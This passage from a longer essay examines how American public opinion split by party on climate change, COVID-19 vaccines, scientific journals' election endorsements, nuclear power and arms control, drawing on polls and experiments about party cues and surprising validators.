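Republican voters may have followed their own leaders into scepticism, and may also have reacted against Gore, Clinton and Obama, whose support for climate action was a cue from the opposing party. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) looked for evidence of this reaction. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a running measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They used software to track party cues and other possible influences in news coverage over the same period, and compared these with the measure of scepticism.

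Scepticism rose and fell with the cues from party leaders. The connection was clearest for cues from Democrats, and it held among Republican voters. This pattern is consistent with a backlash, but timing alone cannot prove one. For example, a climate bill in Congress would put more Democrats on the news and also give industry a reason to spend more on opposing it. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, showing party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They conclude from both kinds of evidence that Democratic leaders' support for climate action made Republicans more sceptical. Nicholson's experiments with endorsements by Obama and McCain also support this conclusion.

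Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* does not fit this theory well. It came out in 2006, a year of record media attention to warming, and it made the country's best-known Democratic campaigner the face of the issue. The theory predicts a backlash, but the share of Republicans who said that warming had begun was slightly higher in March 2007 than a year earlier. Big Think's commentary on the 2007 Gallup poll noted that Democrats had become more worried while most Republicans were unmoved. Perhaps Republicans who disliked Gore had already made up their minds about warming. They may also have reacted more strongly once a Democratic president could act on it.

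Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, makes a broader case for leaders' influence. Conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about climate change, and opinion shifted with the amount of partisan rhetoric over time, between countries and in experiments. But following the news made no difference to whether conservatives accepted evolution. If general hostility to science explained their views, following the news should have had more similar effects on the two subjects. Conservatives had reasons to reject evolution long before modern politicians gave them cues, but they had few settled opinions on climate change, which is hard for a layperson to judge. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) gives that difficulty as a reason people rely on cues from their party.

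Democrats also react against the other side. *Backlash or reinforcement?*, a study of opinion around Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017, suggests that his administration's hostility to climate policy strengthened belief in climate change among Democrats and independents. Republicans' beliefs hardly changed. This would help explain why Democrats account for most of the recent growth in the partisan gap.

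### Whether advocates could have prevented it

In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger puts much of the responsibility on the people who wanted action. He argues that scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s but neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. Badly designed legislation then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with the Republicans. On this view, different choices of allies could have kept climate change out of party conflict.

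Heninger's best evidence that the split was avoidable comes from abroad. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The left was more willing than the right in ten of them, and the American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest. There was no significant gap in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. General hostility between parties does not explain the difference, since France and South Korea are about as politically divided overall as the United States. Across the 14 countries for which he had both measures, Heninger found no correlation between general political division and the gap on climate.

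The comparison makes it hard to argue that concern about the climate is inherently left-wing. The survey is five years old, though, so it cannot show whether those seven places are still united. It also covered personal sacrifice, and people who agree on that may still disagree about a carbon tax.

It is unclear whether American environmentalists had a realistic way to keep climate change from becoming partisan. There is little evidence that they ignored Republicans. At least one environmental lobbyist who worked in Washington from 1990 to 2001 has described building coalitions with conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and winning some battles alongside them. These coalitions were breaking down by the time he left, because people who worked with the other side had begun to lose access and donations. It is also unclear which Republican could have done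 for his party what Gore did for the Democrats. Gore had been interested in the subject since he was a student, and environmentalists could not have created a Republican equivalent at will.

Later events also count against the idea that a prominent Republican would have been enough. Senator John McCain co-sponsored a national bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced such a system as governor of California. McCain became his party's presidential candidate in 2008, yet Republican belief in warming fell steeply over the next two years. Heninger could fairly reply that McCain arrived too late, after voters had come to associate the issue with one party. An ally of the same standing in 1990 might have made more difference, but we cannot tell from the history.

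A rival explanation is that the conflict was unavoidable because the interests on each side were so large. Serious climate policy threatened the main business of oil and coal companies, which were rich enough to win over one party if the other turned against them. The conflict became serious in the 1990s, when politicians first proposed measures that would have cost those companies a lot of money. This account explains why the ozone treaty caused so little trouble, since replacing a few industrial chemicals was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. It also fits the comparison between countries, since six of the seven places without a gap import nearly all their oil and gas. The exception is Britain, which has been a large producer.

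However, clashing interests do not fully explain why the division followed party lines. Oil companies had previously favoured Republicans only slightly, and coal had powerful Democratic allies, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who co-sponsored the Senate's 1997 resolution against a one-sided treaty. The conflict could have pitted coal and oil states against the rest. It followed party lines partly because Republicans were already the more business-friendly party and partly because the Democrats had put Gore on their national ticket.

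Both explanations can therefore be partly right. The industry would probably have fought strong climate policy whoever proposed it, but if Gore had been less prominent, it might have had to fight within both parties. Keeping him at a distance would also have carried a risk, because without him perhaps neither party would have pressed for action.

### Industry, think tanks and unpopular remedies

Nobody seriously disputes that an organised campaign against climate science took place. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* records that corporations and conservatives spent large sums on spreading doubt. Historians and social scientists disagree about how the campaign affected voters. McCright and Dunlap argue that sceptics exploited journalists' habit of presenting both sides of a story to get far more attention than their scientific standing deserved.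 Merkley and Stecula, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, see relatively little evidence that the misinformation reached the public directly or influenced it much.

The news coverage in late 1997 supports Merkley and Stecula. Krosnick and his colleagues found that 79% of television stories about global warming included someone asserting that it existed, while only 8% included anyone expressing disbelief. In newspapers, the figures were 61% and 15%. Strong Republicans became less likely to expect warming during these months, even though the news mostly presented it as real.

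The campaign may still have mattered a great deal if it worked through politicians. After 1994, sceptics appeared at congressional hearings in numbers similar to those of mainstream scientists, and Republican leaders could repeat their arguments as expert opinion. Voters would then have taken their cue from politicians without reading the think-tank reports themselves. This explanation fits the order of events and the research on party cues, but nobody has measured how much of the partisan gap it accounts for. Fossil fuel companies' own efforts do not fully explain the gap, since most of the companies had stopped attacking the science by about 2000, well before the steepest fall in Republican belief in climate change.

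Unpopular remedies gave these opponents something to attack. The 1993 tax would have raised everyone's energy bills, and the Kyoto treaty exempted developing countries even though every senator who voted had already objected to that. During the autumn of 1997, the share of Americans willing to pay more for energy to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72%. Some Republicans may also have come to doubt the problem because they disliked the proposed solutions, a tendency psychologists call solution aversion.

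But Republican voters never rejected climate policy as a whole. In early 1998, 80% of strong Republicans still wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses. Even in 2026, Kennedy and Pula report, 54% of Republicans wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, well over twice the share who thought warming was mostly due to human activity. If dislike of climate policies had been the main cause of Republicans' doubt about the science, fewer of them should have supported the policies than accepted the science.

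The growing hostility between the parties must have contributed as well. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, closely link the climate split to this hostility. But general hostility cannot fully explain the split, because Guber found the parties further apart on global warming than on other social and economic problems.

Cues from political leaders are the best-supported of the proposed causes. Surveys before and after a campaign, comparisons over time and experiments all support this explanation, although they don't establish how much Republicans were following their own side and how much they were reacting against the other. Organised opposition probably mattered too, mostly by changing what Republican politicians said. The proposed remedies for climate change made that opposition easier to promote, but the evidence that they turned voters against the science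 is indirect. The claim that climate advocates contributed to the split has the weakest support. Other countries have avoided a partisan split over the climate, but few of them had an oil and coal industry as powerful as America's, and nobody has shown that advocates could have overcome it by choosing different allies.

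## What vaccines show about who delivers the message

COVID-19 vaccines deeply divided American voters within a year of becoming available, while climate change took about two decades. Many people were still making up their minds during that year, so researchers could test whether it mattered who recommended the vaccine. One team counted vaccinations instead of asking people whether they intended to get vaccinated.

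### How vaccination came to divide by party

Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about COVID-19 at first. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from March 2020 in which 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By that autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher.

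The vaccines arrived during this split. In October 2021, 91% of Democrats had taken one, compared with 62% of Republicans. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) blame the gap on Republican leaders who played down the disease and repeated false claims about the vaccine. Age, race, income, education and living in the countryside also affected who got vaccinated, but party mattered most. According to *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, party still predicts COVID-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance.

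Views on older vaccines seem to have been less partisan before the pandemic. Larsen and his co-authors noted in 2023 that the parties were starting to move further apart on flu vaccines and immunisation in general.

### Whether people trust the agency or the person in charge

When the pandemic began, both parties trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines. In early 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted it for information about the coronavirus, according to the health research organisation KFF. By September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, only about 40% of Republicans trusted it for information about vaccines.

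In 2025 President Trump put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, in charge of the health department, and the earlier trend in trust began to reverse. The figures below come from KFF polls reported in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

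| Trust the CDC on vaccines | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | about 40% | about 48 points |
| April 2025 | about 70% | 51% | about 19 points |
| September 2025 | 64% | about 40% | about 24 points |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

Trust in the Food and Drug Administration, which approves vaccines, shifted in a similar way. WYDaily (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2025, trust in the agency's vaccine information fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rose from 42% to 52% among Republicans. Among all adults, it fell only from 61% to 57%.

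Many people evidently judge an agency partly by who runs it. Democrats' trust in the CDC had already fallen 24 points by September 2025, when the agency still recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases. It later cut that number to 11, which gave Democrats a reason to object to the advice itself, and their trust fell another nine points. The polls cannot show how much of the earlier fall was a reaction to Kennedy and how much was a reaction to other things his department had done.

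But a change of leader did not restore Republicans' trust in the CDC. Their trust rose by about 10 points, then lost most of that gain while Kennedy was still in charge. Trump was also president in early 2020, when large majorities of both parties trusted the CDC, so the president's party cannot be the whole explanation. In another 2026 poll, reported by PBS, 80% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approved of what federal health agencies had been doing under Trump. The Republican figure is almost twice the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC on vaccines in January, so many of them apparently approve of how the agencies are now run but still distrust the CDC.

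Some of the distrust has spread to agencies that Kennedy doesn't run. The de Beaumont Foundation, which sponsored the second poll, reports that trust in state health agencies fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%. Trust in the CDC fell about twice as far, from at least 74% to 50%. Professional bodies may have benefited. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* describes a March 2026 poll in which 35% of people trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics' vaccine guidelines more than the CDC's, and only 8% trusted the CDC's more.

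### Endorsements from politicians and doctors

Listeners may find a messenger persuasive because they share an identity, such as support for the same party, or because they believe the messenger knows the subject. A messenger who has nothing to gain from the message, or even something to lose, can also persuade by seeming sincere. A surprising validator is someone who endorses a position that their own side is thought to reject. Such a person usually combines shared identity with apparent sincerity, so it is difficult to tell which of the two persuaded listeners.

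*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including a video of Trump. Others saw an endorsement from Democrats, including a video of Biden, and a control group saw none. Unvaccinated participants who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than the control group. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get the vaccine.

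Neither set of politicians had medical expertise, so expertise cannot explain the difference. Shared identity could explain it, but so could surprise, because Republicans expected Biden to recommend the vaccine and may not have expected Trump to. The effect was linked to how much participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, so it looks more like they were taking a cue from their party than responding to Trump's sincerity.

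An experiment that Baxter-King and his co-authors ran in October 2020 comes closer to testing the effect of a messenger's party when the message is unsurprising. They asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take a free, safe and effective vaccine if it became available within weeks. Some read that Trump had endorsed it. As a president seeking re-election, he stood to gain from a quick vaccine, so people had no reason to think he was speaking against his interest. About two-thirds of the control group said they would probably take the vaccine, and Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 percentage points. Democrats and independents who leaned Democratic became less willing to take it, while strong Republicans became more willing.

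A better test of expertise came from other participants, who read that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had endorsed the vaccine. His endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points and worked about equally well in both parties. When he and Trump endorsed the vaccine together, Fauci's support cancelled out the damage from Trump's.

The researchers repeated the experiment the following spring, after Trump had begun to criticise Fauci harshly, and this time Fauci's endorsement had no detectable benefit. But all 7,249 participants were still unvaccinated, and the people most willing to listen to Fauci had probably got their vaccine by then, so the result doesn't show that Trump's criticism made people see Fauci as partisan.

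In the same experiment, endorsements by Biden and Barack Obama lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 and 11 points. Unvaccinated Democrats also reacted against the endorsements, though shared identity should have made them more receptive. Perhaps they felt little loyalty to the party, or took the need for a famous endorser as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. Baxter-King and colleagues had not expected the result and do not claim to know why it happened.

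None of the endorsements in that spring experiment helped on average, including Trump's, which is hard to reconcile with Pink's finding. But Pink's participants watched a video of Trump, while Baxter-King's read a few words in a survey question. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) also used video and also found that Trump helped. Among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, those who watched him endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes, rather than no, when asked if they intended to get it. A third group watched an expert present facts, but the study cannot cleanly separate identity from expertise because Trump and the expert also said different things. A further trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only mixed evidence that Trump was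 especially persuasive to conservatives.

Baxter-King and his co-authors had more success when they left politicians out. In June 2021, telling people that the CDC recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that policy by 6 points, from about 24%. In late 2022, telling people about an expected winter surge and the value of boosters raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points. Republicans and Democrats responded by similar amounts both times. Several of the other messages had little or no effect, but they didn't divide people by party either. This matches Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that arguments can persuade partisans whatever their leader thinks.

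### Trump's endorsement as an advertisement

Because people who tell a pollster they intend to get vaccinated may never do it, Larsen and his co-authors bought advertisements on YouTube and counted vaccinations. Their 27-second video opened with a local Fox presenter saying that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine. It then played part of a Fox News interview in which Trump recommended the vaccine to people who didn't want it, many of whom, he said, had voted for him. The researchers had reason to think he would be persuasive, since 40% of unvaccinated Republicans in their survey that summer had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, while 23% had that much confidence in their own doctor's advice and 11% in scientists'.

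The campaign ran in October 2021 in 1,014 counties, which the researchers chose at random from those where fewer than half of people had taken the vaccine. About six million people saw the advertisement. The researchers estimate that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in all. The advertising cost $96,409, or a little under $1 per extra vaccination.

This estimate is very uncertain. An advertisement with no effect would produce a result at least this good about 10% of the time (a one-tailed p-value of 0.097), and the more usual two-tailed test would double that figure. At the low end of the researchers' 90% range, the campaign produced about two extra vaccinations per county, at a cost of $59 each. At the 95% level, they could not rule out that it had no effect. The result was even weaker when they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger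 counties more weight. A Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated cost $24 per vaccination, so Trump's advertisement may have been much cheaper than paying people or more than twice as expensive.

Even if the advertisement worked, the trial cannot show why. The comparison counties saw no advertisement from the researchers, so an equally well-made video of a family doctor might have worked as well. Larsen and his colleagues acknowledge this. Trump was also not clearly speaking against his interest, since he was proud of the vaccine. A caption in the video referred to the success of Operation Warp Speed, his administration's vaccine development programme.

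### Where surprising validators fail

Trump's supporters did not always follow him. When he recommended the vaccine at events in the autumn of 2021, crowds of his strongest supporters booed. In the advertising trial, counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote gained about 259 more vaccinations each than counties where he had won more, which implies that the advertisement did little or nothing where his support was strongest. Larsen and his co-authors suggest that neighbours in very conservative places may have pressured people to refuse the vaccine. A leader's endorsement seems to help an unpopular position only while his followers still think he speaks for them on that subject. Similarly, John McCain's support for limits on emissions did not stop Republican belief in global warming from falling.

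Timing matters too. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* points out that Trump's endorsement had worked well in studies from summer 2020, when the vaccine was hypothetical and few people had a settled view of it. By April 2021, half of American adults had been vaccinated, and the rest had heard months of political argument. Trump had also done little to publicise his support after leaving office, so a short video competed with everything else his supporters were hearing.

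A validator may also put off people on the other side. Baxter-King's results suggest that Trump's endorsement would have put off more people than it attracted if it had reached the whole country in October 2020. Larsen's team largely avoided this problem because YouTube showed their advertisement most often on the Fox News channel. A politician who gives a speech or sponsors a bill cannot choose the audience this way.

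And organisations may not want the validator's help. After the trial, the researchers talked to social media and pharmaceutical companies about a larger campaign, but the companies were reluctant to use Trump.

### When scientific journals endorse a candidate

Some scientists have used the influence their expertise gives them to take sides in elections. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how voters reacted when they learned of the endorsement. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told about half of his American participants about it and the rest about the journal's new visual design. Everyone read the same reminder of *Nature*'s prestige, so the two groups received the same information about its expertise and differed only in whether they learned of its political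 position.

The table shows how far the endorsement moved each group's answers, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied. By convention, a change of 0.2 is small and a change of 0.8 is large.

| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* gives well-informed advice | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists give well-informed advice | −0.13 | +0.05 |
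| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All the losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters was. Trump supporters also became less willing to use the journal. During a surge in infections, when the information could have been useful to them, Zhang offered participants articles from a choice of sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the figure was 14 points lower among those who had.

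The journal gained almost nothing, since the endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's view of Biden or Trump. The endorsement did the most damage among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to take sides. Surprise may make a politician who agrees with the other party look honest, but it makes an expert who backs the other party look like an opponent.

Zhang's experiment shows that an endorsement can reduce trust in a journal, but not how much trust *Nature* lost. He measured reactions only once, a few minutes after people read about the endorsement, so the damage may have faded. Most Americans probably never heard about the endorsement.

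Later work makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one journal. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 people, using what several journals had published about the candidates in 2020 and 2024. Trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives. It hardly changed among liberals, according to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, a commentary strongly critical of the endorsements. The loss among moderates matters because it means the journals are not only losing the trust of people who already disliked them.

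*Nature* endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 anyway. Its editors had replied to Zhang's study that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out" (quoted in Stewart-Williams). This is an argument about duty, which an experiment on trust cannot refute. But editors who take this view should expect to lose trust, mainly among people they had hoped to persuade.

### Scientists who post about politics

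Individual scientists take sides far more often than journals do. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) examined the Twitter accounts of almost 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a position on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

To measure how much credibility scientists lose by revealing their politics, the researchers asked 1,704 Americans to rate invented scientists. They randomly varied each scientist's field, gender, seniority and university, along with a short biography and a real tweet that revealed the scientist's politics. Because they varied politics separately from the signs of expertise, this is the cleanest test of shared identity among these studies. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

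| Scientist's posts | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | little difference | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | little difference | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Scientists gained very little credibility from sharing their audience's politics and lost a lot from having opposing politics. Even Republicans found a strongly Republican scientist less credible than a neutral one. However, they were 12% more willing to read an opinion piece by a moderate Republican than by a neutral scientist. Shared identity may therefore do more to make people listen to an expert than to make them believe the expert.

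Democrats punished Republican scientists more severely than Republicans punished Democratic ones. This may reflect greater hostility among Democrats, but the two sides' tweets may also have differed in how much they offended the other side. The main results held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,000 new participants.

Avoiding candidates and party labels only partly protects scientists' credibility. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility, and he suggests that recommending a policy is less risky than recommending a candidate. But Alabrese and her co-authors found in a further test with economists that Republicans gave less credibility to those who merely shared research that clashed with Republican views, and even less when there was a signal that the economist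 was left-wing.

An institution can also lose its independence through a policy campaign, even if public opinion doesn't change. In the 1980s, about 60% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences signed a petition against Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defence system, known as "Star Wars". Pielke later asked Frank Press, a former president of the Academy, why it never studied the system's technical merits. Press said he had believed politicians would dismiss any report, even one by a balanced committee, because the Academy appeared to have already taken a side.

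## How party divisions over nuclear power and nuclear arms rose and fell

Besides missile defence, Americans in the 1980s argued about whether to keep building nuclear power plants and whether to stop making nuclear weapons. Many of the same people protested against both the plants and the weapons. Nuclear power is now the energy source on which the parties' voters disagree least, but arms control treaties, which senators of both parties used to approve by huge majorities, have become partisan.

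### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Some of the strongest early supporters of nuclear power were Democrats who wanted the government to build reactors. Senator Albert Gore Sr. co-sponsored a bill for this in 1956. The argument then was about who should own the reactors. Opposition to the reactors themselves grew in the 1970s, mainly among environmentalists and people living near proposed plants, but in 1976 voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict nuclear power.

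On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but tens of thousands of people protested in Washington that May. In their 1980 platforms, the Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while the Republicans promised to speed up the use of nuclear power. This gave voters who knew little about reactors a party position to follow.

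The split never became as wide as the one over climate change. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* tracks responses to one question since 1994, when 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy. Support reached 62% in 2010, fell below half in 2016 and recovered to 61% in 2025. Democratic support has exceeded 50% only four times since 1994 and has never passed 54%. The issue may have stayed fairly quiet partly because companies had almost stopped building reactors, which left little to fight about.

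### Support rose in both parties, but the gap did not close

Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who want more nuclear plants grew from 43% to 59% in five years. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), the parties were closer on nuclear power than on any of the other five energy sources in the poll. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) also found nuclear power the least divisive. But only one of the four questions below suggests that the partisan gap has been shrinking.

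| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 74% | 46% | 28 points | Wider than in 2023 |
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center, 2025) | 69% | 52% | 17 points | 16 points in 2020 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 points | 10 points in 2022 |
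| Country should put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 points | Apparently narrower than in 2021 |

Support for nuclear power has risen in both parties, which matters more for passing laws than the size of the gap between them. But nuclear power is the least divisive energy source partly because the others have become more divisive. In 2020, 65% of Republicans wanted the country to prioritize wind and solar power over fossil fuels. By 2026 only 28% did, compared with 83% of Democrats. On Gallup's question about how much emphasis to put on each energy source, the parties are now 59 points apart on wind and 49 on solar.

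A person's opinion of nuclear power is therefore a weak guide to their party. If the two parties were the same size, someone who wanted more nuclear plants would have a 57% chance of being a Republican (69 out of 121), while someone who wanted more emphasis on wind would have a 79% chance of being a Democrat (81 out of 103). Opinion on nuclear power differs more by sex than by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more plants, and the difference appeared within both parties. Most people also hold their views mildly, according to the commercial pollster Bisconti Research (2026).

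### Why some Democrats changed their minds

Climate change gave people who care about the environment a reason to reconsider nuclear power. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. Only 13% mentioned safety, still the most common worry among opponents. Pew did not publish these answers by party, so they don't prove that climate concern is why Democrats moved toward nuclear power.

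Democratic leaders had also begun to signal support for nuclear power. The party's 2020 platform endorsed it for the first time since 1972. In 2022, Congress passed Joe Biden's main climate law, which included tax credits for existing and new reactors, without any Republican votes. On Pew's question about whether the government should encourage nuclear power, the whole increase among Democrats came between 2022 and 2023. That timing fits the shift by party leaders, but it also fits the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Gallup suggests that inflation may have contributed to the rise in support. The surge in electricity demand from AI data centres came too late to explain much of this increase.

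In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The act cut the fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, charges developers of advanced reactors, and offered prizes for the first to succeed. It also directed the commission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. The lead sponsor was Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from the coal state of West Virginia, and her Democratic partners included Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Senate's most persistent campaigners on climate change. The two parties didn't have to agree about the climate to support the bill, since one could value the jobs and energy supply and the other the lower emissions.

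The Senate passed the act by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 393 to 13. Those totals exaggerate the agreement a little, because the sponsors had attached the act to a popular bill that funded fire services. But the House had passed a similar standalone nuclear bill that February by 365 to 36. The act was also easy to support because it changed how a regulator worked, cost little and took nothing away from either party's supporters.

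### Data centres and a president's endorsement

The nuclear coalition has since gained richer backers among technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have joined pledges to expand nuclear power greatly, and Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Republican support on Gallup's main question rose 12 points between 2023 and 2025, more than Democratic support did. But Donald Trump returned to office in that period, so the polls cannot show how much of the rise came from the demand for electricity.

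Trump has issued four executive orders to expand nuclear power. No backlash has appeared among Democrats so far, although the research on out-party cues gives reason to expect one. Democratic support has kept its 2023 gains on Pew's question about government encouragement, and it is 10 points above its 2021 level on Gallup's question about emphasis. This may be because Democrats still hear support for nuclear power from their own side. The law that Trump signed in July 2025 kept many of the tax incentives for nuclear power, while his administration cut those for renewables.

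The coalition has weak points. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) describes Democrats as still divided. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, had discussed new plants with Trump, and at a climate conference that autumn some pro-nuclear campaigners drove a truck showing her in a Trump-style red hat. The joke might please people who already like both politicians, but it also ties nuclear power to Trump. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and pro-nuclear Democrats in Congress objected to the loss of the regulator's independence.

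Support also weakens when a plant might be nearby. Gallup (2026) found that 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area and 45% favoured one, though opposition had fallen from 63% in 2001. Democrats and Republicans were 19 points apart on this question, almost twice the gap on whether the country should emphasise nuclear power. If data centres lead companies to propose many more plants, the parties could divide over particular sites even while their leaders agree on the general policy.

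### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal started the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. The idea was easy to explain, and it spread quickly as relations between the two countries worsened. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That November, freeze measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them, and national polls usually found about 70% of the public in favour.

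The campaign began with support from members of both parties. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced the freeze resolution in the Senate together. But Kennedy was one of the best-known opponents of President Reagan, and Hatfield was among the most liberal members of his party. A freeze would also have stopped the large arms build-up that Reagan had under way. He argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's sincere supporters.

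In 1983 the House passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, with most Democrats in favor and most Republicans against. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected it. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Most voters liked the idea, but too few cared about it more than about the economy or their party.

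The campaign may still have influenced Reagan. He first said publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, when the movement was near its peak, and opened talks on long-range missiles that June. But he strongly disliked nuclear weapons himself, and little came of the talks until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. In 1987 the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles instead of merely halting production. The treaty had the support of 91% of the Republican senators who voted on it.

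### The Nunn-Lugar programme

By late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads spread across several of its republics. Somebody might steal or sell them, or a republic might keep them. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democratic chairmen of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because members of Congress were afraid to vote for foreign aid during a recession.

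Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican with long experience of foreign policy. Harvard experts briefed senators from both parties on what could happen to the weapons. Nunn and Lugar presented the new bill as a way to protect Americans, and most of the money was for transporting, storing and destroying weapons. The Senate approved the bill 86 to 8 within weeks of the first plan's failure. Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited.

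The new bill was cheaper and narrower than the old one, and the senators had heard the briefing by then, so the Republican co-sponsor may not be the only reason it succeeded. The programme also had an advantage over the Freeze because it paid to destroy another country's weapons and did not require any American president to give anything up.

### Why a hawk's signature is persuasive

Richard Nixon had built his career on fighting communism, so when he visited communist China in 1972, few Americans could accuse him of being naive. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Voters know less than the president about whether a rival can be trusted. A dove, who prefers cooperation, might seek a deal even when it is unwise, but a hawk, who prefers confrontation, would seek one only if it looked safe. A hawk who makes peace is thus a surprising validator, someone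 whose unexpected support gives voters reason to think the deal is safe.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, put this into a mathematical model. Each politician judges a level of military spending by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military and f is the rival's share. The term 1 − m is what remains for everything else. The fraction measures the country's strength relative to its rival, and g is how much the politician cares about that strength, so hawks have a higher g.

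Suppose the country spends 25% of its resources on its military and the rival spends 20%. A treaty would cut these shares to 20% and 10%, but the rival might cheat and stay at 20%. The table uses invented values of g, 1.25 for a hawk and 0.8 for a dove.

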